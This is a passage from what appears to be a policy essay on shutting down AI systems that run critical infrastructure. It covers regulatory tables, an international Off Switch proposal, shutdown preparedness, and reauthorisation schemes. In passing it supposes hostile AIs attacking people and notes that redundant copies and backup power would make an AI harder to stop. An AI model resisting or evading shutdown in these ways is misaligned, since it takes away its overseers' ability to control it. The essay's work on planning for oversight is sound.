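| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, if the AI is high-risk | Not expressly | Applies to infrastructure from December 2027 |
| Montana's bill as introduced | Yes | Yes, with a tested fallback | Removed before the bill passed |
| Montana's enacted law | No | No, only a risk management policy | In force |
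| California's SB 1047 | Yes, for the largest models | No, but the developer had to consider disruption | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Yes | Yes, through older automation or manual control | Voluntary |
| DORA | No, but firms must be able to leave a supplier | Yes, with a tested exit plan | In force for financial firms |

Only one binding rule in the table requires a tested way to manage without a supplier. It was written for banks and insurers and is not specifically about AI.

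### National and international off switches

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, perhaps for decades. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as the likely result of present AI development. Governments would build the Off Switch before they agreed on whether to use it. It could have several levels, which would differ in how long a halt lasted and which activities it covered. An early version might work in the United States alone.

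Barnett and Scher recognise that false alarms could be costly, and that earlier bans, such as the one on biological weapons, mostly covered technologies with modest short-term benefits. In discussing emergencies, they ask how circuit breakers could stop failures from spreading through power grids and stock markets. But their questions about the design of the Off Switch are about who should control it, when to press it and how to win support for it. They do not ask how people would keep running services that had come to rely on the AIs.

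If governments stopped companies from training more powerful models, the AIs already running water plants could carry on, and the loss would mostly be the benefits of the new models. But a halt to deployment could remove an AI that a city needs that day. The proposal's levels could reflect this difference by having an authority stop new training immediately, then withdraw existing AIs sector by sector as each sector passed a drill on its fallback. That would be too slow if the AIs were already attacking people, so the authority would also need a faster option and a clear idea of the harm that option would do.

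Gruetzemacher outlines a plan for lost services. He argues that leaders will order a large shutdown only if they believe people can survive it, so preparing for a shutdown reduces the risk from AI. He names food, medicines and backup power as priorities. Food is probably the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster, though he finds that no state has acted on their work. He cannot tell from public information whether the US government's plans would cope with a national loss of infrastructure. He also thinks preparation could deter a hostile AI, since a threat to cut the power is more believable from a government that could withstand the outage.

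This reverses the third premise of the five-step argument, reluctance to stop. If that reluctance comes from the expected harm, stockpiles and generators make the off switch more usable without any change to the AI. Gruetzemacher doesn't estimate what the preparations would cost or how far they would reduce the harm, and he leaves the details for medicine and energy to later work. Stix and colleagues likewise call for emergency plans that are broad and easy to put into effect, but they do not set one out.

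Redundancy also creates a problem for anyone trying to remove an AI. A vendor that runs copies of its model in six data centres protects its customers against a fire in one of them, but people who want to stop the model must then reach all six. Data centres also have backup generators, as hospitals do, which would keep the AI running if the power were cut. Operators should therefore distinguish spare copies of the AI, which make it more reliable but harder to remove, from other ways of delivering the service, such as a manual mode or a conventional controller, which make the AI easier to do without.

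Gruetzemacher suggests safeguards that would work even against a very capable AI. People would keep physical switches that could quickly shut down large power systems and that no cyberattack could bypass. Restarting the systems would take two people on site. Robots would need regular reauthorisation from human-controlled systems, and this check would be built into the robots' hardware.

The same idea could apply to an infrastructure AI. If its permission to operate expired every three months, people would have to decide to keep it running, whereas now it runs until someone acts to stop it. Officials who feared a blackout would probably renew the permission each time without much thought, and a missed deadline could itself cause a blackout. A regulator could make renewal more meaningful by requiring a drill on the fallback. If the fallback fell short, switching the AI off would hurt the public,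 so a better penalty would be a limit on growth, like the one American regulators imposed on Wells Fargo. The AI would keep its present work, but the operator could not give it more until the crew passed the drill.
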